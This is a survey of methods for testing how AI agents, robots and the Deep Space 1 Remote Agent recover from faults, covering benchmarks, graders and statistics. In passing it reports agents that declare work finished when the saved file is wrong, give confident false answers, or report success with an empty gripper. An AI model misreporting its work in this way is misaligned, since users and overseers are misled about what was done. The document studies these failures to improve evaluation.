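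Even on common tasks, an agent's conditional success should be compared with how often it repeats a success without a fault, not with 100%. An agent that solves every task 80% of the time will repeat only about 80% of its earlier successes. Kraishan measured this variation and found that two fault-free runs of the same model ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, with a range of 41.7% to 84.4% across models. He counted a run with a fault as recovered if it ended in the same state as the model's fault-free run. After timeouts, renamed parameters and wrong values, 59% to 60% of runs met that test, which is within ordinary variation. Only a missing tool clearly lowered the rate, to 39.9%.

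Scoring an agent by whether it matches its own earlier run is convenient but imprecise. If the agent makes the same mistake in both runs, the second counts as a recovery. If it sends the laptop to the home in the fault-free run and then sensibly sends it to the office in the second, the second counts as a failure. The comparison also doesn't detect a wrong number that the agent only repeats to the user, because that doesn't change the final state. Scoring against the task's written standard avoids all three problems, and the tester can still run the fault-free version twice to measure the variation.

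### Unneeded changes, leftovers and false answers

For successful runs, the tester can also report how much the plan distance exceeds the minimum for a valid route. If home delivery has become impossible and the minimum is 5, for delivery to the office, an agent whose new plan has a distance of 9 made four unnecessary changes. The tester should count bookings, purchases and notices, but not searches or refused calls. Otherwise an agent that looks carefully for a second courier will seem to have an unstable plan.

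Side effects need a separate count, because an agent can make few changes and still leave unwanted ones behind. *Planning with Minimal Disruption* (2025) weighs changes to the initial state against action costs. It offers an exact calculation and a faster one that adds up changes action by action, which can overstate the total. For a finished run, the tester can compare the final records with those the task called for. A laptop still on reserve and a duplicate courier booking each count as one side effect, while a reservation that the agent made and then released counts as none.

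*AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026; not the Gupta behind ReliabilityBench) checks both the result and how the agent reached it. Agents work in an isolated copy of GitLab, a service for managing software projects. To pass, they must leave the right files and issues, carry out the required reads and verification, and give a correct final response. These requirements are fair only if the task states them.

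Failures also differ in how much harm they do. In Kaynar and colleagues' runs with faults, Claude Haiku recovered almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 but gave a confident false answer more than three times as often.

### Repeating the runs

One run per task is enough to detect a large effect, like the 18-point loss above, but not a small one. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) estimates that a tester needs about nine runs per agent for an 80% chance of detecting a real two-point improvement, and 36 for a one-point improvement.

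Repeating each task also shows whether an agent is consistent. Suppose one agent always solves the same 80 tasks out of 100, and another solves any task with probability 0.8. Both average 80%, but if each task is run three times, the first agent succeeds every time on 80% of tasks and the second on only about 51% (0.8³). *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports this stricter score as pass^*k*, which counts a task as solved only if all *k* runs succeed. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) recommends reporting what share of the variation in results lies between tasks, which is all of it for the first agent and none for the second. This matters for recovery because an agent that fails inconsistently may need a retry, while consistent failure suggests there is something the agent cannot do.

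Runs of the same task tend to resemble each other, so five runs of each version on 100 tasks don't give 500 independent results. *Lost in the Request* therefore averages each version's runs on each task and takes the difference between the two versions. It then draws a new set of tasks at random from the originals, allowing repeats, and recalculates the average difference. It does this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the resulting averages is the confidence interval.

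Some runs will have no result, for example because the test software crashed. Dropping them could favour an agent that tends to cause crashes. In one of Gupta's comparisons, agents with guidance reached the correct final state in 161 of 192 planned runs, with one outcome unknown, while agents without it did so in 142 of 192. He calculated the gain twice, counting the unknown run first as a failure and then as a success, and reported a range of 9.9 to 10.4 points. If twenty runs had been missing, the range would have been too wide for readers to trust the result.

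### How people judge a recovery

Records can show whether a laptop arrived, but not whether the agent was right to apologise to the employee before looking for another courier. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked people to judge this kind of choice. Its benchmark, BackBench, has 50 tasks that begin after an agent has done some harm. In one, the agent has posted a file of sensitive employee information in a public channel instead of a private one. To recover well, the agent should delete the message, check who still has access, share the file in the right place and tell the people affected.

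Li and colleagues first had 20 participants with programming skills compare written recovery plans and explain their choices. From their responses, the researchers identified eight qualities that people value: thoroughness, focus, likelihood of success, speed, prevention of a repeat, avoidance of new harm, communication, and respect for the user's choices. They then collected judgements on 1,130 pairs of plans. People tended to favour fast, narrowly targeted plans, even when these were less thorough or did less to prevent a repeat. The importance of each quality varied with the setting. For instance, communication and respect for the user's choices mattered more in mental health support, and speed mattered more in traffic routing.

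People often disagreed about which plan was better. Two people rated each of 130 pairs, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.15, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that people want different things from a recovery, but careless rating or nearly equal plans could also explain it. Whatever the cause, one person's preference is a poor basis for a score. A tester should have several people judge each pair and use their preferences only to rank recoveries that have already passed the factual checks.

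The researchers also used the judgements to improve an agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote ten recovery plans for each task, and another model chose which one to carry out. That model was GPT-4.1 using the eight qualities in one version, and a small model trained on the 1,130 judgements in the other. People and GPT-4.1, acting as an automatic judge, then compared complete runs from both versions and from Claude working without this help. The table shows the estimated chance that each kind of judge would prefer the first system named.

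| Comparison | People | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Eight qualities over no help | 61% | 75% |
| Trained model over no help | 67% | 67% |
| Trained model over eight qualities | 57% | 40% |

Both preferred either form of help to none but disagreed about which was better. Li and colleagues point out that the two leading systems were too close to rank with confidence. GPT-4.1 may also have been biased, because it had chosen the plans in the version it ranked first and judged the runs from summaries it had written. A tester should use a judge that had no part in producing the runs and let it read the tool log directly.

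These comparisons are relative, so the winner of a pair may still have left the file public. BackBench also tells the agent what harm has occurred, so its scores don't measure whether the agent would have noticed it.

### Checking an automatic grader

A program that compares final answers with a reference is usually reliable when there is one right answer. Tian and colleagues checked 100 of their tasks by hand, and their program agreed with human judgement on 97. Language models are more useful for questions that need interpretation, such as whether an agent treated a tool's reply as a problem, but their reliability depends heavily on how the tester phrases the question.

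Kraishan first asked a model to sort agents' reactions into three groups: no reaction, acknowledging the problem, and noticing it but explaining it away. The model's labels agreed only weakly with his own (kappa 0.47), mostly because it chose "explaining away" where he chose "acknowledging", and he based no conclusions on the three groups. He then reduced the question to whether the agent had treated the result as a problem, and agreement rose to 85.9% (kappa 0.69). Kappa is lower than the percentage because it corrects for chance agreement, which would exceed 50% for two graders who chose each label at these rates.

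He also didn't tell the grading model which runs contained a fault, and he had it grade fault-free runs in the same way. By its grades, agents reported a problem in 26.8% of fault-free cases where the tool call had succeeded, partly because the simulated services produce errors of their own. That figure makes his 58.8% detection rate for silent faults much less impressive. For pairwise comparisons, Li and colleagues show the judge each pair in both orders and record a tie if its choice changes.

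## Checking what the agent could have known

Suppose the courier's tool replies "Booking confirmed" but stores no booking. The agent tells the employee to expect the laptop on Thursday, and it never arrives. The agent may have looked up the booking, found nothing and sent the notice anyway, or it may never have looked. A score based only on the notice and the missing laptop cannot distinguish these two failures.

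Failing to check the record and ignoring what it shows need different remedies. An agent that never looked might have acted correctly if it had seen the record, but making an agent look again won't help if it ignores what it finds. Roh and Han (2026), in *Before Reasoning Can Fail*, found a similar split in agents that answer questions by searching documents. Some answered wrongly before reading enough of what they had found, and others after reading a relevant passage. Only 11–13% of wrong answers showed both problems. When the software refused any answer until the agent had opened a document, accuracy rose by 15 to 20 points on questions where the agent would otherwise have read nothing.

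### Before use, after use, or never

*SSCBench*, published in October 2026, records when evidence against the false claim becomes visible to the agent in each run and when the agent first uses the affected fact. The agent uses a fact when it relies on it or discusses it in a message, or puts it into a tool call. Just looking it up doesn't count.

Here are two runs with the false booking confirmation:

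| Step | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Books the courier and reads "confirmed" | Books the courier and reads "confirmed" |
| 2 | Looks up the booking and finds no record | Tells the employee to expect the laptop on Thursday |
| 3 | Tells the employee to expect the laptop on Thursday | Looks up the booking and finds no record |
| 4 | Stops | Stops |

In run A, the evidence appears before the first use, so the agent ignored it. In run B, the evidence appears after the first use, so the agent had seen nothing to contradict the confirmation when it wrote to the employee. It should still have corrected the message after step 3. If run B had ended at step 2, the evidence would never have appeared.

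Correct uses of the fact also count, such as when an agent writes "the courier has no record of our booking, so I am trying again." The benchmark can therefore classify runs whether or not the agent made the error.

### What counts as evidence

An observation must meet five conditions to count as evidence against the false claim:

| Condition | Courier example that fails it |
|---|---|
| The source is at least as authoritative as the claim | The employee guesses that nobody is coming |
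| It concerns the same thing | The record for another laptop is empty |
| It covers the same request | The agent looked up the record before booking |
| The fault has not altered it to match the claim | The look-up also shows the false booking |
| With what the agent already knows, it is enough to contradict the claim | The record is empty, but new bookings take an hour to appear |

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes checks that can return "unknown" as well as true or false, because a change may take time to show. For example, if a courier booking is slow to appear, an agent that assumes it failed might book a second courier.

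Counting an agent's checks is a poor substitute for examining what they could reveal. *A Decade in a Day* (2026) found 581 runs in which an agent reported finishing its work but the saved file was wrong. In 569 of them, the agent had made some kind of check.

Each case also needs a demonstration that the agent could have found the evidence in time. Without it, an agent that never saw any evidence may have had none to find. The researchers recorded a sequence of ordinary tool calls, starting just after the fault, that exposed valid evidence before the first use. The calls could use only permissions and information available to the agent. The fault had to be active during the recording because a fault-free run cannot show that the look-up still contradicts the claim under the fault.

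In the courier case, a script could make the booking, receive the false confirmation, and look up its reference number. The case qualifies if the look-up shows no booking and the documentation says that new bookings appear immediately.

### Four faults and five models

The benchmark has 120 cases, 30 for each type of fault, in the airline and retail environments of τ-bench.

| Fault | False information | Where the contrary evidence is |
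|---|---|---|
| Return date | A return flight is earlier than it really is | The outbound flight, in the same reply |
| Payment source | The payment is of the wrong type | The payment identifier, in the same reply |
| Item option | An ordered item has the wrong option | The product record, once the agent has matched it to the item |
| Suppressed update | A reservation has changed, although it has not | A new look-up of the reservation |

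Each of the five models attempted a case only if it had first solved the same task without a fault. Three of the models repeated their runs, bringing the total to 1,191 runs with a fault. The main results use one run per model and case.

When updates were suppressed, agents relied on the false success in 101 of 141 runs. The agent had seen contrary evidence beforehand in only 17 of those 101 runs. It saw such evidence afterwards in another 27 and never saw it in the remaining 57.

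| Model | Runs | Evidence before use | After use | Never | Relied on the false success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 30 | 25 | 1 | 4 | 18 or 19 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29 | 29 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 2 | 20 | 3 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27 | 1 | 6 | 20 | 26 or 27 |

The last column is derived from the published totals, which don't show whether one run belongs to DeepSeek Flash or Claude Sonnet 5. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra relied on the false success every time, but they had contrary evidence beforehand in only two runs combined, so their results provide almost no evidence of whether they would ignore an unchanged reservation. DeepSeek Flash usually looked in time, and it accounts for at least 13 of the 17 runs in which an agent saw the evidence and relied on the false success anyway.

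All 84 runs without timely evidence relied on the fault, compared with 17 of the 57 that had it. The models that looked may also have been better at handling what they found, so this doesn't prove that looking made the difference. A paired experiment that removed a cue to re-read the reservation is more convincing. Without the cue, the number of runs with a check fell from 61 to 18 out of 115, and reliance on the fault rose from 76 runs to all 115. With the cue, 54 runs obtained the evidence in time, but the 18 checks made without it all came too late.

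Removing one small feature of the interface raised the reliance rate from 66% to 100%. In 11 of 89 groups of repeated runs, the same model on the same case fell into different timing conditions. A tester therefore can't predict the timing from the model and the task alone, and has to classify every run.

### Evidence in the same reply

The return-date and payment faults show more clearly whether agents ignored evidence, because the evidence against the false information always arrived with it. Agents relied on the wrong return date in all 149 runs and on the wrong payment type in 89 of 150. When the fault was in the item options, they relied on it in 15 of the 25 runs where the evidence came first and in 32 of the 33 where it came later.

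"Visible" here means only that the agent had enough information to find the contradiction. To reject the wrong return date, for example, it had to compare two flights and realise that the traveller could not return before leaving. Failing to make that comparison is different from noticing the conflict and carrying on.

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, came closer to showing that agents noticed. They altered tool results on questions that a model had already answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts. When web search results were altered, models abandoned the right answer in 56% of these cases, averaged over 14 models. Deferring to a search can be sensible if the fact may have changed, but the rate was above half even for facts that never change. Two Qwen reasoning models had noticed a problem before they failed, since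 they mentioned a conflict in 88–96% of the runs in which they passed on a wrong result from a calculation tool.

Another approach is to give every agent the same half-finished run. *RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) inserted a plausible wrong value into recorded e-commerce runs and had ten models continue them. The models could get the correct value by calling the original tool again. They identified a problem and acted on it in only 21–34% of runs. Among those runs, they completed the task 66% of the time if they called the original tool again and 39% if they didn't. An agent can therefore fail to notice the problem, to fetch the right value, or to use it. *RITE* excluded outdated values because the agent had no information showing that they were outdated.

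### When failing to check is itself a fault

One could reply that the agent should have looked for the evidence. Every case in *SSCBench* gives it a way to look, so "it never saw the evidence" sounds like an excuse for carelessness.

An agent can be at fault for believing a success message when the message is weak evidence that the step worked. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (Penkov, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent connected to laboratory equipment whose software reports success as soon as it accepts a request. The software accepted one badly formatted command and then discarded it, so the caller believed a power supply was on when it was off. Penkov and colleagues therefore require a second call to read the device's state after each command. An agent that knows this rule and skips the second call has made a mistake, even if the power happens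 to be on.

The reply is weaker when, according to the documentation, success means the work is done, as with the suppressed updates. Checking may still be worthwhile, depending on the stakes. If a look-up costs one cent and prevents a $50 loss whenever a confirmation is false, it saves money on average if more than one confirmation in 5,000 is false. But an agent cannot do this calculation if it has no idea how often the tool is wrong.

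Checks can be very effective. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied agents that kept using an old request format after a service had silently changed. The agent recovered in 94 of the 97 runs where it sent an outdated request and then read back the stored record. When agents had complete documentation, telling them to read back the record raised success from 46% to 91%. These runs took 6.5 model calls per task, compared with 2.9 when the old format still worked, though the 6.5 includes repairing the error as well as finding it.

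Even when the service automatically returned the stored record after every change, 77 runs failed. In 59 of them, the agent received a record showing the wrong state but did not try again.

In the courier example, the score for run B should depend on how the documentation defines "confirmed". If it means "we have received your request", the agent was wrong to promise a delivery at step 2 without checking. If it means "a courier is booked", the promise was reasonable, and the agent's mistake was failing to correct the message after step 3. Run A is wrong under either definition. A tester who wants the agent to check even after a clear confirmation should say so in the task and count the extra calls in nominal runs too.

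### The first error and the final position

A tester who looks only at an agent's final position would miss an error that the agent later corrected. In 17 of the suppressed-update runs, the agent relied on the false success despite earlier evidence, and in 14 of those it still supported the false claim at the end. In another 27, the agent saw the evidence only after making the error, and in 26 of those it no longer supported the claim at the end.

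Late evidence was less effective with item options, where 20 of 32 agents still supported the false claim at the end. Even if an agent corrects its statement, the employee may already have stayed at home, or the agent may have released the laptop for someone else to use. Tests should score separately whether the agent avoided the error, corrected its statement and repaired the consequences.

People can locate the first error reliably. Three reviewers working independently chose the same step in 84 of the 86 runs where all three found an error. General-purpose automatic graders did much worse. A language model given the run's log, the tool descriptions and the company's policies found the exact step in 34% of the runs that relied on a fault. Adding a description of the fault and the relevant evidence raised this to 49%. The best result, 51%, came from an adapted version of AgentRx, a program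 for diagnosing failed runs.

AgentRx was better at detecting that an agent had relied on the fault, as long as evidence of the fault appeared at some point. It caught 93% of such runs when the evidence came before the agent relied on the fault and 90% when it came after. It caught only 9% when the evidence never appeared, so a study using this grader would greatly undercount those failures. AgentRx also wrongly flagged 16 of 30 runs in which the agent had met the fault without relying on it. The benchmark's own program, built around these particular faults, picked the same step as the human reference in 75 of the 79 runs where both found an error.

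Newer models have the same difficulty with other failures. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five closed models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to name the earliest step that caused a run to fail. The models were right in 43–52% of short runs and 25–39% of long ones.

Graders can also lack evidence. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) describes one test in which AI graders accepted wrong answers 90 times out of 90 when the tool's output omitted important limits. When those limits were included, the graders rejected the answers 90 times out of 90.

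### A checklist for published results

Before accepting that agents ignored evidence of a silent fault, a reader should ask:

1. Did the researchers demonstrate that the agent could get valid evidence before using the false information?
2. In how many runs did the evidence appear before use, after use or never, and what did the agents do in each group?
3. Did the documentation, instructions or interface give the agent a reason to check?
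4. Does "recovered" mean that the agent avoided the error, corrected it later or repaired its effects?
5. Who or what located the error, and how closely did the results match human judgement?

Kraishan found that agents missed a wrong value in about 41% of trials, which shows why the second question matters. Each fault altered only one reply, so repeating the look-up could often have exposed it. Some values also conflicted with information the agent might already have, such as a fuel level above the tank's capacity. But Kraishan did not record whether contrary evidence had appeared before the agent used the value, so we cannot infer from the 41% how often agents ignored evidence. The same caution applies to the very low silent-fault scores in ToolMaze.

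## Recovery tests for robots and spacecraft

Suppose a robot has to fetch the reserved laptop from a warehouse shelf. If its gripper misses the box, the robot may get only a camera image in which its own arm hides half the shelf, whereas an agent gets a message when a courier refuses a booking. A failed attempt can also do damage. A refused booking leaves the courier's records unchanged, but a clumsy grab may knock the laptop to the floor and break the screen, which no later action will repair. If the box starts to slip, it keeps slipping while the robot works out what to do.

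In May 1999, NASA let a planning program fly a spacecraft and fed it simulated failures. Engineers had to deal with uncertain sensors, irreversible actions and time pressure.

### A planner in charge of Deep Space 1

NASA launched the Deep Space 1 probe in October 1998 to try out new technology. Operators normally send a spacecraft a timed list of commands. Remote Agent, a program from NASA's Ames Research Center and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), instead received goals, such as running the ion engine for up to 12 hours, and worked out the commands itself. It had a planner, an executive that carried out the plan, and a diagnosis program that compared sensor readings with a model of the spacecraft.

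When something failed, the executive first tried a quick fix, such as turning an unresponsive camera off and on again, according to JPL's *Computer Program Assumes Spacecraft Command*. If that did not work, it asked for a new plan, and if the problem was too serious, it gave up and waited for help from Earth. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) reports that Remote Agent had less than half the capacity of a 20 MHz processor. The spacecraft therefore had a safe configuration in which it could wait for a new plan (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000, *Remote Agent Experiment*), an option that an aircraft in flight usually lacks.

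The engineers could not count on anything breaking during a few days of testing, so they simulated failures by giving Remote Agent false sensor readings. If it took too long to resolve one, the spacecraft's ordinary protection software would shut it down and take over. JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) describes four simulated faults:

| Date | Simulated fault | Response |
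|---|---|---|
| 17 May | The camera would not switch off | Made a new plan with the camera left on |
| 21 May | An electronics unit failed | Reactivated the unit |
| 21 May | A sensor failed | Recognised that the sensor was faulty and the device it measured was not |
| 21 May | A thruster was stuck off | Switched to a different set of thrusters |

JPL mentions a new plan only for the camera fault. The other three faults tested diagnosis and local fixes, so only one of the flight's four successes gave clear evidence about replanning.

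The thruster fault shows how an agent can recover without a full diagnosis. The spacecraft was drifting from its intended direction, and either of two stuck valves could have caused the drift. The diagnosis program could not identify which valve was stuck, but changing the control mode would solve the problem in both cases. In Tewari's terms, further investigation would not have been worthwhile.

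Safety concerns also limited what engineers could test with the camera fault. In the original six-day script, they would have cleared the fault partway through and told Remote Agent that the switch worked again. But mission managers worried that turning the camera off would affect its temperature, so the engineers kept the fault active throughout a shorter two-day script. This prevented Remote Agent from switching the camera off, but the flight therefore did not test whether the software would return to normal operation after a repair.

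### The fault nobody had scripted

The test began at 11:04 on Monday morning, California time. At about 7:00 on Tuesday, the team noticed that Remote Agent had not turned off the ion engine as planned. The spacecraft was healthy, but the executive had stopped carrying out the plan.

The cause was a deadlock, in which two processes each wait for the other. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, trace it to a gap between checking for a signal and starting to wait for one:

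1. Process A checks a counter, sees that no new signal has arrived from process B, and decides to wait.
2. Before A starts waiting, B sends a signal.
3. A starts waiting for the next signal, having missed the one that just arrived.
4. B will not send another until it hears from A.

Remote Agent could not recover from this by itself. The engineers used its low-level commands to collect information and then stopped the test. By late afternoon they had found the cause, and overnight they prepared a six-hour script for the remaining objectives. They also wrote a fix, but the mission managers thought it had not been tested enough to send to the spacecraft. Remote Agent ran again on Friday with the flaw still in place, because the team judged the failure very unlikely to recur in six hours.

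It did not recur, but a message about the state of the ion engine was lost before it reached Remote Agent, so the software's record no longer matched the engine's actual state. Remote Agent stopped the start-up sequence, which Nayak and colleagues consider the correct response given the information it had. The mismatch turned out to be harmless. Bernard and colleagues say that resending each reading at intervals would have avoided the problem.

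JPL reported that the experiment met 100% of its objectives. This figure measures capabilities demonstrated, such as making a new plan after a failure, rather than the share of failures recovered from, so the experiment could meet every objective and still reach a deadlock that only people on the ground could resolve.

### What a fault list leaves out

Remote Agent received all four scripted faults as false readings about the spacecraft. These faults tested how the software responded to broken equipment, but the deadlock was in the software itself, so no list of equipment failures would have included it.

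More repetitions might not have helped either. The team ran the program about 3,000 times on Earth without seeing the deadlock. If those runs had been independent and had matched flight conditions, the chance of a deadlock would have been below about 0.1% per run, with 95% confidence. The failure on the first flight could have been very bad luck, but a difference between test and flight conditions is a more likely explanation. The deadlock depends on the exact timing of the two processes, which varies with the computer and the other programs running on it. The team ran most of its fault tests on simulators and used the most realistic equipment mainly for nominal runs.

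The team chose test cases for the planner so that every pair of parameter values appeared together at least once. These tests missed a problem that arose only from a particular combination of three values: the engine's start-up time, the time until the next observation and the time needed to turn the spacecraft. The tests also assumed that a turn took at most 20 minutes, when some took over an hour.

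With little time left, the engineers looked for the moments when a new plan would need a different structure, such as just before an observation. They found 25 and wrote 88 tests around them, instead of trying all 172,800 seconds in the two-day script. These tests exposed two more bugs and showed that the planner would fail at about 0.5% of possible starting times, or roughly 14 minutes of the two days. A tester could use the same method for the laptop task by making the courier refuse just before and just after the other courier's booking deadline.

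Model checking, in which a program explores every possible order of events in a simplified version of the software, can also find timing errors. Havelund and colleagues used it on part of the executive in 1997 and found five errors. One followed the same pattern as the deadlock that later occurred in flight, though the code that failed had not yet been written. After the flight, they gave themselves a weekend to find the new error from the source code and succeeded, but they already knew roughly which processes were involved and recognised the pattern from 1997. Building the 1997 model had taken about 12 person-weeks, which helps explain why the method covered only part of the program.

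### When a corridor closes

Some physical faults change the route but not the task. For example, the warehouse robot might find a corridor closed while carrying the laptop to the loading dock. *D\* Lite* (Koenig and Likhachev, 2002) describes an algorithm for finding another route without repeating the whole search.

In the grid below, the robot can move one square up, down, left or right. Each number is the distance to the dock at A5. The robot starts at A1, moves to A2, and discovers that A3 is closed. Where the closure changes a distance, the grid shows the old and new values.

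| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 4 → 8 | 3 → 9 | 2 → closed | 1 | 0 (dock) |
| **B** | 5 → 7 | Wall | Wall | Wall | 1 |
| **C** | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

D\* Lite measures distances from the dock and not from the robot, because these remain correct as the robot moves. It repairs the map in two stages:

1. It follows the effects of the closure outwards. The distance at A2 relied on A3, the one at A1 relied on A2, and the one at B1 relied on A1, so it discards all three. It stops at C1, which is also six moves from the dock along the bottom row.
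2. It works back from C1 to calculate the new distances: 7 at B1, 8 at A1 and 9 at A2.

The robot then turns around and takes the nine-move route through the bottom row. The algorithm has calculated three new distances and reused the other eight. For simplicity, the example assumes that every square already had a distance. D\* Lite normally uses an estimate to guide its search and skips squares it does not need.

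The savings are much larger on a real map. D\*, an earlier algorithm whose behaviour D\* Lite reproduces more simply, was 10 to 100 times faster than searching from scratch after each discovery. Robot builders have used this family of algorithms on a Mars rover and on the vehicle that won the DARPA Urban Challenge, a race for driverless cars, according to IDM Lab's *Fast Replanning*.

The new route keeps none of the three moves that remained in the old one, so by plan distance this is replanning, not plan repair, although the algorithm does reuse its earlier calculations. It also plans from the map as given, so if the obstacle at A3 is a person who will step aside in two seconds, the robot will make a nine-move detour when it could have waited. If the laptop breaks on the way, no route will help, because the robot needs a different laptop.

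### Retrying a movement or changing the plan

Many recent robot tests examine vision-language-action models, which take a camera image and an instruction and directly produce the movements of a robot arm. The faults in these tests often require only a second attempt at the same movement. In *RePO-VLA* (2026), for example, the simulator holds the gripper open for about a second as it starts to grasp an object. With this fault, the model π0.5 completed about 15% of tasks. To recover, it had to regain its grip, but the object, the goal and the order of steps did not change.

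A dropped object can test whether a robot detects the failure as well as whether it can try again. *ReViP* (2026) includes tasks in which the simulator makes the arm drop a piece of cheese or a carton of juice. A model that relies too heavily on its joint positions may carry on to the destination with an empty gripper and report success, even though the camera image shows that the object is missing.

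Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-RECOVER*, built a larger benchmark that separates retries from recoveries that need extra steps. They started from LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. They ran several models on 130 tasks and saved the states that resulted when something went wrong, which gave 2,178 failure states for the test. They did not inject any faults, so in the terms used here these are mostly the robots' own mistakes.

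In the test, a model must complete the original task starting from one of these states. The table shows an unweighted average over six models and four groups of tasks, calculated from the published results. Its examples come from the warehouse.

| Level | What the robot has to do | Warehouse example | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repeat the movement | The gripper missed the box, which has not moved | 33% |
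| 2 | Adjust the movement | The box has turned slightly | 22% |
| 3 | Restore the object first | The box has tipped over and must be upright before the robot can lift it | 14% |
| 4 | Restore something else first | The robot has knocked another box into its path | 3% |

Levels 1 and 2 leave the task plan unchanged, while levels 3 and 4 require the robot to add a step. A single recovery score would therefore depend heavily on the mix of levels, and this collection has more of the easier failures. The averages are approximate. Two of the models have identical results in seven of the 16 combinations of level and task group, which may be a copying error.

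The same models did much better on the standard tasks. On average across the task groups, OpenVLA-OFT completed 97% of the standard tasks but only 23% from the failure states, and GR00T N1.5 completed 87% and 18%. These gaps also reflect task difficulty, because the tasks on which models fail tend to be harder in the first place. Recovery may also be impossible from some of the failure states. Four people demonstrated recoveries from 413 failure states, but Liu and colleagues used those states for training and kept them out of the test. Demonstrating recoveries from a sample of the level 4 test states would show how much of the 97% failure rate was avoidable.

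How often a model takes in a new image also affects its results. These models choose several movements at once and carry them out before taking in the next image. Recovery generally became less frequent as the number of movements rose from 4 to 32. Testers should therefore report this number, since it could be the only difference between two versions of the same model.

Recovery rates on physical hardware are also low. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) measured how often models recovered from their own failures on a low-cost robot arm. The rates ranged from 3% for SmolVLA to 31% for π0.5. These rates can be based on few failures, however. ACT, an older method, recovered in two of 31 opportunities.

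### Missing objects and broken cups

When an object is missing, a robot has to decide what to do about the task. In *Evaluating Long-Horizon Robot Planning under Uncertainty*, Muriki, Aravindan and colleagues (2026) tested this with seven long tasks in a simulated house. In one, the robot has to turn off the bedroom lights and bring a full jug of water to the living room. The researchers could replace an object with an acceptable substitute, remove it, put it in a closed container or add distracting objects. They also varied the robot's initial memory, which could be accurate, incomplete or out of date. For example, the robot might remember the jug being on the dining table when it was in the fridge.

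Three planners each attempted 90 combinations of task, house and memory five times, for a total of 1,350 runs. All three used GPT-5.6 Luna. ReAct asks the model for one action at a time. VLM-TAMP has the model set intermediate goals and uses a symbolic planner to reach them. Tru-POMDP keeps a list of weighted guesses about where things are. The efficiency score multiplies the share of requirements met by the ratio of a person's action count to the robot's, up to a maximum of 1.

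| Planner | Tasks completed | Efficiency, accurate memory | Efficiency, outdated memory | Runs with an action attempted too early | Runs with repeated actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 45% | 0.71 | 0.52 | 46% | 2% |
| VLM-TAMP | 32% | 0.37 | 0.43 | 14% | 30% |
| Tru-POMDP | 33% | 0.39 | 0.47 | 23% | 41% |

Comparing the two memory columns is like comparing early removal with a mid-run failure. ReAct's score fell by 0.19 when it had to discover the true situation. The other two planners scored higher with false information, which Muriki and colleagues cannot fully explain. They suggest that a mismatch may trigger more exploration, but did not test this.

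ReAct's efficiency score was 14 points lower when an object was missing and 19 points lower when one was in a closed container. These comparisons are imprecise because not every change applied to every task. In some unsuccessful runs with a missing object, ReAct kept returning to places it had already searched. The scoring does little to test whether a robot stops when it has good reason to. It drops any requirement that involves the missing object and scores the rest, so a robot can get full marks without telling anyone that the object is missing.

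VLM-TAMP had the fewest premature actions, as one might expect from a planner that checks preconditions. But it sometimes reached the end of its plan and stopped with the task unfinished. PLANEX avoided this mistake in 1971 by checking the goal after every action.

In these tests, the house changes before the robot starts work. *DualTHOR* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) instead makes actions fail during the run. Its simulator has 356 household tasks for two-armed humanoid robots. When a robot picks up a full cup, for instance, it might succeed 80% of the time, spill the contents 10% of the time and break the cup 10% of the time. If the cup breaks, the robot has to find another one.

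The researchers ran each task with actions that succeeded 100%, 50% or 20% of the time. On tasks that needed only one arm, GPT-4o controlling a robot called X1 succeeded in 52%, 45% and 28% of runs. On tasks that needed both arms, a planner called DAG-Plan, which also used GPT-4o, fell from 37% to 23% and then 12%. GPT-4o is an old model, so the decline in success is more useful than the scores themselves.

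The small drop from 52% to 45% suggests that retrying worked fairly well. If a task had three actions that each worked half the time, a robot that never retried would complete all three only one time in eight. The results at 20% are harder to interpret because each run was limited to 50 steps. An action that succeeds one time in five takes five attempts on average, so a task with ten such actions would take all 50 steps on average, even if the robot always made the right choice. The scores also don't separate failures that a retry can fix from broken objects that the robot has to replace.

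### A procedure test with a running clock

A tester could adapt the Deep Space 1 faults to examine how a language model handles an emergency procedure on a simulated spacecraft, aircraft or industrial plant. The model would receive the written procedure and the instrument readings, and each fault would have two versions that call for different responses:

| Fault | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
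| The camera will not switch off | The second attempt works, so the model should keep its plan | Every attempt fails, so it should plan around the extra power use |
| A reading is abnormal | A second instrument disagrees, so the sensor is probably faulty | A second instrument agrees, so the device probably is |
| One of two valves is stuck | One action fixes either valve, so the model should take it | Each valve needs a different action, so it should find out which is stuck |
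| A status message never arrives | The model can request the reading again | It cannot, so it should put the equipment in a safe state |

The simulation should keep running while the model thinks. If it pauses, a model that takes five minutes to answer correctly will score as well as one that takes five seconds, even if a tank would have overflowed after two minutes. The tester should also run each fault with the clock paused, as a control. If the model succeeds only with the clock paused, its problem is speed, and letting it reason longer would make the live result worse.

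The test should include some irreversible commands, such as venting a tank, and the procedure should list them. The tester can then record whether the model checked a doubtful reading before giving one of these commands.

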